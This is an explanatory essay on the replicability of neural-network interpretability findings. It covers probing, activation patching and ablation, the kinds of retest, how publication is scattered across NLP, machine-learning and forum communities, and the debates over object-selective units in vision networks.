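# Do interpretability findings replicate? Scattered publication, repeated tests and the evidence for AI safety decisions

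## What an interpretability finding claims and what it means to replicate one

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design a training process that sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers how the finished system recognises a face or completes a sentence. Researchers have to work it out by recording what happens inside the network and by interfering with it. Their findings range from modest ones, such as that a certain neuron is active on pictures of dogs, to full descriptions of an algorithm the network uses.

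Replicating a finding means testing it again, with fresh data or by independent means. People in the field see the need for this. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the main groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regret that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has been commonplace. What counts as a fair test depends on what the original researchers claimed.

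### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps called neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks turns negative sums into zero. The result for a given input, such as a picture or a text, is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold, often zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

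Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, also contain attention heads that move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from those tokens into the current position in proportion to their weights. When processing "her" in "Anna lost her keys", a head might put most of its weight on "Anna".

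Researchers often speak of a "unit" instead of a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything in a network that produces a single number for each input, including neurons and weighted combinations of neurons. The broader definition is useful because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This may be because networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features, a hypothesis called superposition. An attention head produces many numbers at once, so it doesn't fit the definition, though researchers make the same kinds of claims about heads.

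### What a finding can claim

People who call a neuron a "dog neuron" may mean that it responds to dogs, that it represents dogs, that it causes the network to answer "dog", or that it belongs to a set of units that together carry out a procedure for recognising dogs. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that a unit responds to something, researchers run many inputs through the network and record the activation on each. A common shortcut is to look only at the inputs with the highest activations and ask what they share. An invented case shows what the shortcut can miss. Suppose that a neuron fires on 90% of dog pictures and on 30% of all others, and that dogs make up 5% of the pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, 500 show dogs, and the neuron fires on 450 of them. It also fires on 2,850 of the other 9,500. So a dog appears in 450 of the 3,300 pictures on which it fires:

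P(dog | fires) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

When the neuron fires, the chance that the picture contains a dog rises from 5% to 14%, so about six in seven of the pictures it fires on have no dog. If the neuron happens to fire hardest on dogs, someone who looks only at the top twenty pictures will see a dog in every one and have no reason to suspect that it usually fires on pictures without dogs.

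The scoring method also affects which explanation of a neuron looks correct. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats. If the score uses only the inputs that activate the neuron, the overly broad label "animal" does as well as the correct label, "pet". If the score measures how often the neuron fires when the concept is present, "dog" does as well as "pet", though it is too narrow. They tested 18 scoring methods by randomly deleting half of the correct labels in one check and adding superfluous labels in another. A sound method should give the altered labels a lower score, and five of the 18 did so in both checks.

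In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with real neurons. They tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, all from the small group with the highest ratings. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test cases that fit its explanation, and only half of the cases on which it fired fit the explanation. Each rating was based on ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues point out that the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" could get a perfect rating for a neuron that fires only on "2000", because "2001" would rarely appear in five random excerpts.

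A claim that a unit or a layer represents something goes further, because it implies that the network has the information and uses it. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. If a probe can tell dogs from other animals, the layer carries enough information to do so, but nothing later in the network may depend on that information. A probe's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. Huang and colleagues found that a probe combining 16 neurons whose explanations were close to a given concept scored 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

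Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that a successful probe justifies saying that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. By that standard, claiming that the model "represents" refusal also requires intervening on the network to show that the information affects what the model does.

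Testing causal claims also requires interfering with the network. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a network into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". If copying in an activation from "the capital of Italy is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something that decides between the two. The test doesn't reveal what the two runs have in common, such as that the answer should be a city. Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers switch a unit off or replace its value with a neutral one, and see what the network does without it.

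Huang and colleagues tried patching on their GPT-2 XL neurons. If a neuron represents years, then replacing its value on "The year after 2023 is" with its value on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer in this way. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random groups, although patching all the neurons in a layer could have strong effects.

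A missing effect is hard to interpret, though. Suppose the invented dog neuron is one of ten with the same firing rates, the ten fire independently of one another both on dogs and on other pictures, and the network answers "dog" when at least six of them fire. With all ten working, it recognises 99.8% of dogs. With one ablated, it still recognises 99.2%. The ablated neuron contributed exactly as much as each of the other nine, but an experimenter might well conclude from such a small drop that it does nothing, because ablating a neuron with no influence on anything later in the network would give almost the same result.

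Real networks have this kind of redundancy, and sometimes they also actively compensate for a removed component. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer of a language model led another attention layer to increase its effect. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating one readable unit, which separated function words such as "the" from content words, barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the feature over many carriers. The paper proposes removing the feature from all its carriers at once. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) generalizes the point with a mathematical model in which patching and ablation measure different quantities. A component can therefore be important even if ablating it has no effect, and a successful patch doesn't prove that the component is necessary.

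The most ambitious claim is that a set of units, called a circuit, implements a particular algorithm. Researchers who make this claim must say what each step computes, and their description should predict behaviour that nobody has looked at yet. Suppose they claim that one group of units detects floppy ears, another detects snouts, and a third identifies a dog only when both are present. The network should then classify a cat wearing a false snout and floppy ears as a dog, but not a spaniel whose ears are hidden under a hat. In one test listed by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced the parts of a supposed curve detector in an image network with simple handmade substitutes and checked whether it still worked.

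An explanation that passes its tests may have rivals that would pass them too. Lin and Liu (2026) make this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*: "Validation is not identification." A circuit claim based on patching depends on the assumptions, usually unstated, that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that patching does not activate a normally dormant parallel route, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question.

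### What counts as a retest

Scientists use the vocabulary of retesting loosely. The Center for Open Science (2025), in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*, admits that its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, records that a definition from the Association for Computing Machinery swapped the two words altogether. The distinctions themselves are simple:

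| Retest | What stays the same | What changes | For the dog neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Network, inputs, code | Nothing | Run the original script on the original 10,000 pictures |
| Reanalysis | Network and question | Defensible choices in the analysis | Use a higher firing threshold, or ablate with an average value instead of zero |
| Replication | The claim and its stated conditions | Data or implementation | Take 10,000 new photographs of the same sort, or write new code from the published description |
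| Generalisation test | The claim | Model, task or kind of input | Look for such a neuron in another network, or try cartoons |

The Center for Open Science calls reanalysis "robustness", but the scope of the term varies slightly. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, also applies the term to rewritten code run on the same data.

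Whether a study is a replication or a generalisation test depends on what one would conclude if it failed. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study in which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. If the dog neuron fired on only 40% of the dogs in a new batch of ordinary photographs, that would cast doubt on the claim, whereas if it didn't fire on cartoon dogs, most people would just note a limit. Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit to what a result would mean before they see it, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss an unwelcome failure as a test of something else.

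Success in one kind of retest is a poor guide to success in another. The best figures come from social and behavioural science. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports on a programme with 865 researchers. Of 143 papers, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. When independent analysts reanalysed the data from 100 papers using their own choices of method, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow range, and 74% led to the same conclusion. Of 164 papers retested with new data, 49% replicated. These rates may not apply to research on neural networks, but the reasons for treating the tests separately still apply there.

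### Why an exact copy does not settle the matter

A neural network looks like an ideal subject for replication. Anyone who has its weights can copy it exactly, feed it identical inputs, record every activation, and delete a neuron and put it back. Experiments on people lack this control because nobody can run the same person through an experiment twice from the same starting state.

Even so, plain reproduction can give different results. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), running the same code with the same random seed on a different graphics processor shifted several scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis included an optimisation that gave a different result on the other machine.

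Testing a copy of a network also gives no evidence about other networks. Training starts from random numbers fixed by a seed, and a different seed gives a different network even with the same design and data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two such networks to have "the same" component. It could have the same function, sit in the same place, appear at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region among the weights. Trott compared attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, across nine seeds in each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. These heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position varied a good deal more than their timing. A claim about a particular head in a particular layer may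 therefore fail in another seed even though the claim about function and timing holds. Sharkey and colleagues' criteria for an ideal test network include being open and available in several seeds, and researchers have mostly worked with networks that meet only some of the criteria.

Even when the network stays fixed, a finding can depend on the inputs used. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which people gave dramatically different meanings to the same internal directions depending on which dataset the examples came from. The choice of metric also matters. In the invented network with ten dog neurons, ablating one barely changed the share of dogs recognised but cut false alarms from 4.7% to 2.5% of non-dog pictures, so an analyst who counted false alarms would report a large effect from the same experiment. The analyst also decides which layers to search, where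 to set the threshold and what to put in place of an ablated activation. When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, outsiders can try the claim only on some other model, which makes their work a generalisation test.

### How a retest can come out

A finding has *held* when the measurement and its explanation both recur under the conditions researchers claimed for them. The compensation seen in *The Hydra Effect* is a fair example. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it again in several models and across general training text, with single attention heads instead of whole layers. The effect was imperfect and noisy.

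A finding has *held with narrower scope* when it recurs only under conditions that its discoverers had not known to matter. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, whose experiments on frog hearts indicated that nerves act on the heart through a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the result failed, including some of his own. Loewi had used winter frogs. His claim held, but the effect is far harder to demonstrate in summer, when the frog heart responds differently to the chemical.

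A finding is *reinterpreted* when its measurement replicates but its explanation changes. This has since happened to self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes much of the apparent repair to components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact network. On this view, removing a component also removes the reason for the opposition, so what looks like a response to damage is a coupling that already existed. The earlier measurements still hold, but self-repair is no longer the obvious explanation for them.

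A finding is *not recovered* when the measurement does not recur where it should. In a small example from the work on conditional collapse, a numerical threshold seemed to separate the theory's successes from its failures in the first 14 ablation set-ups but did not hold in the next 25. Most failures are harder to interpret. Nosek and Errington note that the original result may have been a false positive, the retest may have missed a real effect, or the two may differ in some condition that nobody has identified. If researchers can get the original neural network, they can at least test it again, varying one condition at a time.

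## Where interpretability results are published and which communities read each other

Researchers can retest only the findings they know about, and interpretability findings appear in many places, each with its own readers and rules. A conference paper has to get past referees, but researchers can post a result on a forum as soon as they have it. The communities also use different words for similar things, so even a careful search can miss earlier work.

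### Conferences, journals, company sites and forums

Much research on language models appears at ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP). BlackboxNLP, a workshop for interpretability research in NLP, first met in 2018, and ACL opened an "interpretability and analysis" track in 2020. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. An ACL paper, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), tests whether steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, can change one concept at a time, and finds that steering one feature often affects many concepts.

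BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) requires double-blind review for full papers, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Two-page abstracts are exempt. The workshop has a special track for repeating established results, and it encourages authors to add random baselines and report effect sizes. The organisers acknowledge that such work is usually hard to publish.

The general machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, publish interpretability papers on every kind of network. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from six of these conferences. In a spot check of 25 answers, the model's matched the researchers' 88% of the time. They then asked the same questions about smaller sets of papers from ACL and CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

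| What the papers claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contribution is a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Experiments test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| People took part in a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Main topic is saliency or feature attribution | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Main topic is mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. Saliency and feature attribution score each part of an input by how much it affected the output. Mechanistic interpretability is, roughly, the attempt to recover the network's internal algorithm. The percentages are based only on what papers claim, so a poor faithfulness test counts as much as a good one. Even so, more than two in five papers at the machine-learning conferences did not claim to have tested faithfulness.

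Workshops at these conferences are less selective than the conferences themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026), in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work at any stage, including papers under review elsewhere, and it publishes no proceedings. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) sought reviewers for its NeurIPS edition who had written papers in the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that this edition drew over 600 people. Some authors prefer a journal with open reviewing. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, published their review of open problems in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

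The explainable AI (XAI) community mainly tries to explain a model's decisions to people, and it overlaps with human-computer interaction, where researchers test explanations on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common there, though they did not survey those venues. A user study can show that an explanation improves doctors' decisions, but the explanation may still misdescribe the network. Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who had used explanation methods in a project. Feature attribution was by far the most popular method, with 24 users, while four people had used mechanistic interpretability. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

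Neuroscience and vision journals publish comparisons between artificial units and brain cells. In 2018, *Nature* published a DeepMind-led study in which a network trained to navigate developed units resembling grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. Engineers who study agents trained in simulators, such as those that learn to drive or play video games, publish in both engineering journals and the proceedings of machine-learning conferences. They can replay a scene with one object removed and see whether the agent acts differently, which directly tests a saliency map that highlights the object.

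Some of the most influential work has appeared on websites run by AI companies or their researchers. Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread on the website Distill. Several of them moved to Anthropic and continued with the Transformer Circuits thread, which Anthropic hosts. No outside editor decides what appears there, although Anthropic has sometimes invited comments. Its 2022 article on superposition included comments from outside researchers, some of whom had already replicated parts of the work.

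People concerned about the dangers of advanced AI also post research on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and argue about it in public comments. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field. Some people in this community advised against formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities.

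### Who cites whom

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, measured citations across a wide range of fields. A search of the database Semantic Scholar for papers whose title and abstract contained at least two of about twenty keywords, such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature attribution", found 3,101 papers. Existing reading lists added 766, and following citations added 1,357. After removing 25 papers included by mistake, Jacovi had 5,199, collected up to the end of 2022.

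For each pair of fields, he compared how often each cited the other. XAI papers in computer science cited XAI papers in psychology and mathematics more often than the reverse. Computer science and engineering cited each other about equally, while most other fields, such as medicine, cited computer science far more than it cited them. Authors also tend to cite only a small part of another field. In the most extreme case, 44% of the citations from computer-science XAI papers to law went to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms".

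Jacovi also found that collaboration and citation across fields were growing. But he scaled each pair of fields to add up to 100%, so the comparison shows the direction of the exchange but not its volume. The collection leans towards computer science and papers that use the label XAI. A paper that used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and none of the other keywords would have matched only once, so it could have entered the collection only through a reading list or Jacovi's manual selection.

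Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) had similar trouble counting publications on mechanistic interpretability for *Unboxing the Black Box*. In the index Web of Science, a search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 publications for 2024, while "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23. (They also give the figure 23 for a narrower search, so it may not be exact.) They report that searches miss relevant papers that don't use the phrase, as well as blogs and forums, which the databases don't list. Searches also return irrelevant papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers have long written about mechanisms. In the medical database PubMed, they found work combining machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour.

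The real number must be much higher than 23. If 19% of the 617 conference papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the sample contains nearly 120 such papers from six conferences. Web of Science returned 32 for 2023 and 2024 combined. Anyone who relied on Web of Science to find earlier tests of a claim would probably miss most of them.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study with a much larger sample, but it covers all research in its fields, not just interpretability. It uses 32,559 papers from NLP, computer vision and NeurIPS, which stands in for machine learning, and compares their citations with what would be expected if authors chose at random from the collection. From 2022 to 2024, papers in each group cited their own group about twice as often as expected. NeurIPS papers cited NLP at 0.38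 times the expected rate. Vision papers cited NLP at 0.11 times the expected rate, but cited NeurIPS slightly more than expected, at 1.12 times.

Random choice is a strict baseline because image recognition researchers have good reason to cite other vision papers, so the low figure for vision and NLP doesn't prove that authors overlooked anything relevant. Still, it suggests that a vision researcher is unlikely to find an NLP result by following references. This matters for interpretability because both fields make claims about single neurons, saliency and probes.

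Interpretability is well connected to the rest of NLP. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around ACL and EMNLP and used a classifier to sort the papers into subfields. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, which was not unusual for a subfield. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, most of whom did not work on interpretability, and only nine answered that it had no effect on their work. But when they read some of the most influential papers from other subfields, they found that these papers cited interpretability findings without relying on them much.

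All these studies depend on academic databases, so they give little information about the division people in the field complain about most, which is between academic NLP researchers and the community that grew up around forums and company sites. The evidence for that division comes mainly from history and the participants' own writing.

### The quarrel over the word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant method in computer vision, which researchers increasingly distrusted. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that his approach was new and important within computer vision. But when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been doing similar work since about 2016. They had linked individual neurons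 to sentiment and syntax, studied attention heads, trained probes and in many cases checked their results by intervening on the network.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it turns inputs into outputs. In the broad technical sense, any study of a network's internals counts, including a probe whose results are purely correlational. The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the community that formed around Olah's work and the AI safety forums. In the broad cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" is another name for AI interpretability.

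Cultural definitions of mechanistic interpretability lead to odd classifications. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's first uses on neural networks to two 2020 papers.

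NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers ignored or reinvented their work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for overlooking about five years of research, including direct precedents and improved baselines. Others said that the newcomers kept reinventing probing or presented published results as new. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected many of these complaints from social media and added their own examples. For instance, NLP researchers were already working on sparse representations in 2018, five years before the mechanistic community widely adopted sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These examples show that some work was duplicated, but nobody has counted how much of the newer work this affects.

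According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into what models do. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept this in at least one case. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together to find an earlier occurrence of a token and predict whatever followed it. On the forums, some argued that a new way of looking at an old problem is valuable in itself. Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had not engaged with specialised NLP venues, and ACL's old policy on preprints had also put people off. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know about the work on the forums.

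The two groups have since moved closer together. Many NLP researchers now call their own work "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that this is partly because the word attracts students and funding. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, the share of explainability papers mainly about mechanistic interpretability rose from 20% at ICLR 2024 to 30% at ICLR 2025. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper for a meeting that the companies Goodfire and Anthropic had called, describes the participants as a mixture of academic and industry researchers.

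Reviews differ on what belongs to the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that change a model's input without looking inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes probes and attribution methods, on the grounds that they can complement mechanistic analysis or sometimes replace it. A reader checking whether a claim has rivals or failed tests could get a different answer from each review.

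### What separation costs and what it brings

Communities that don't read each other can waste effort and lose track of controls. Around 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that later mechanistic work with probes and sparse autoencoders inherited many of the old weaknesses. In 2026 BlackboxNLP was still warning that popular methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It's hard to say how much of this comes from ignorance of the older literature, because NLP researchers had also begun probing without proper baselines, and people don't always use the controls they know about.

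When research communities publish separately, contradictions can also go unnoticed, because somebody has to read both papers to see them. But contradictions can persist even after somebody notices them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which calls for a platform for continuous reviewing, cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because their methods were inconsistent. A shared venue might have revealed the disagreement sooner, but someone would still have had to do the third study.

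The main argument for forums is that they carry criticism and negative results that conferences have been slow to accept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported on LessWrong that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks and that it was giving them lower priority. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this post in their conference paper as evidence that explanation methods have had limited practical impact. Critics have also argued on the Alignment Forum that work on superposition repeated older research on "entangled" representations, and others replied in the comments. Forums are also faster than formal review. A replication submitted directly to BlackboxNLP in 2026 was due by 17 July, received a decision on 8 September and, if accepted, was presented at the end of October.

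Formal venues are starting to publish replications. NeurIPS has a reproducibility track that welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures, and its papers appear in TMLR. The track covers claims published since 2025 in top machine-learning conferences and journals. This excludes older findings and those that appeared only on a company site or forum, including much of the early work on circuits. For now, a failed replication of such a finding may well end up on a forum too, where a search of Web of Science won't find it.

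Forum commenters can point out a missing baseline within hours, without running the experiment. Their criticism is useful only if someone follows it up, and no referee has to confirm that the authors have fixed the problem. Conference referees can require changes before publication, but they rarely rerun the experiments. A forum post with open code that several readers have tried may therefore be better tested than a conference paper whose experiments nobody has repeated.

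The citation studies also don't show which venues publish the most reliable findings. Researchers cite papers in passing, to disagree with them, or because everyone else does, and they read many papers they never cite. A fair comparison would retest similar claims from conferences, journals, company sites and forums in the same way, including claims nobody had doubted.

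## Object detectors and grid cells: selective units claimed in neuroscience and machine learning

Over decades of recording from single brain cells, neuroscientists have found some that are very selective. Certain cells in the visual system respond mainly to complex visual features, and others, deeper in the brain, fire only when an animal is in certain places. Researchers have reported both kinds of selectivity in artificial networks, and others have retested these reports. The debate over object-selective units was mostly about how to measure selectivity, while the debate over place-selective units was about what in the training had produced them.

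### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two image networks that shared the AlexNet design, a convolutional neural network (CNN) in which most units detect one pattern at every position in the picture. One network had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them.

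For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut out the regions responsible and showed them to online workers. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit, so a lamp detector scores 0.83 if 50 of its images show lamps. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 0.75. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 units for buildings and six for different types of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This gave the claim some plausibility, since detecting beds would help a network recognise bedrooms.

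Precision depends only on the images that activate a unit most strongly, so a unit can score high even if it resembles the hypothetical neuron that fires hardest on dogs but usually fires on something else. Zhou and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking units on a separate set of fully annotated scenes, where many of them outlined their object well. But for most of the units, the evidence was the precision score.

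### How one unit can score 0.98 and 0.05

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (*Vision Research*, 2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures to the same units. They ran ImageNet photographs through a trained AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. One of these units seemed to detect monarch butterflies. In the table, recall is the share of monarch pictures that activate the unit above a threshold, and specificity is the share of all other pictures that leave it below that threshold.

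| Measure | How to compute it | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating pictures that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | (mean on the class − mean on the rest) / (mean on the class + mean on the rest) | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the threshold that makes it largest | 0.82 |
| Recall at the top-60 threshold | Share of the class's pictures that are among the 60 most activating | 0.05 |
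| Localist selectivity | Does every picture of the class activate the unit more than every other picture? | No |

Of the 60 pictures that activated the unit most, 59 showed monarchs, which gives the precision of 0.98. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 pictures misses 95% of the monarchs. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of them.

Class selectivity is high for a different reason. The unit was silent on nearly 600,000 pictures, which lowers its mean activation on pictures without butterflies. Its mean on butterflies was 39.2, so a score of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on everything else. With a mean that low, thousands of pictures without a butterfly could still activate the unit strongly.

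Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets through many other pictures. Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold with the highest informedness, over 99% of the pictures that passed were not monarchs. They call this a false-alarm rate, though the term usually means the share of non-monarchs that pass, which was far lower. The two figures differ so much because monarchs, like the dogs in the invented example, were rare, appearing in only one picture in 581. This rarity makes the 99% figure a harsh standard. A unit that caught 95% of the monarchs and fired on only 1% of the other pictures would still be wrong about six times in seven when it fired. The low recall is stronger evidence against the butterfly unit, because it shows that raising the threshold doesn't make the unit a good detector.

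Class selectivity and precision, the two measures that make units look more selective, also disagree. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Asking volunteers what they saw in computer-generated images designed to excite a unit gave different results again. For one unit they all saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". For most hidden units they saw no recognisable object. At least 80% of viewers saw an object for 59% of the output units, but for only 3 to 4% of the units in the two hidden layers tested.

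Gale and colleagues used a somewhat different test from the original researchers, though. In the original test, online workers looked at parts of images and could name a theme with any word, whereas Gale's team counted ImageNet's labels for whole images. A unit that detects wheels could therefore pass the first test and fail the second, while a unit that responds to unrelated things, such as the cat-and-car neuron in the image network InceptionV1, might fail both. The butterfly unit probably responds to a feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. Gale's team say much the same, and accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a question of definition.

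Gale and colleagues also examined units in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that another method had ranked as the best bus detectors. That method compares the region where a unit is active with the region that people have labelled "bus", and counts the unit as a bus detector even if the overlap is only 4%. None of the three units they plotted reached a precision of 0.75. Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier found much more selective units in small recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Those networks had to remember several words at once, and the units responded more to every instance of one letter or word than to anything else.

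### What happens when a selective unit is removed

Even a unit that detects a class perfectly might contribute nothing to the network's performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this at DeepMind in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They removed units one at a time from three networks, trained respectively on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, defined as in the table. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for the small photographs. In the photograph network, removing a selective unit therefore tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. They suggested that selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might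 mislead researchers about how it works.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. When they removed a unit selective for beds from a scene network, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. The network had 365 scene categories, so a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10%.

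The damage to the worst-hit of 365 categories will sometimes be large by chance, especially with only 200 test photographs per category. The researchers therefore also removed random directions (arbitrary mixtures of units), which did less damage to the worst-hit category than removing individual units. They also used three copies of the network, trained from different starting points, to learn to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each category, which category its removal would hurt most. On two new copies, the predictions were right for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for guessing evenly among the categories. This is good evidence that a unit's selectivity is related to what it contributes.

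The two results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity poorly predicts overall damage, and Morcos and colleagues had not measured damage by class. How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When Zhou's team randomly switched off half of a layer's units at each training step, a technique called dropout, the network spread the information about each class across many units, and removing one of them did much less harm.

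Later work supported both sides' measurements. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a replication of the finding about overall performance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered for most classes, some that mattered only for specific ones, and some that did not matter at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity looked mildly beneficial when researchers removed several units at once, which fits the earlier point about redundancy.

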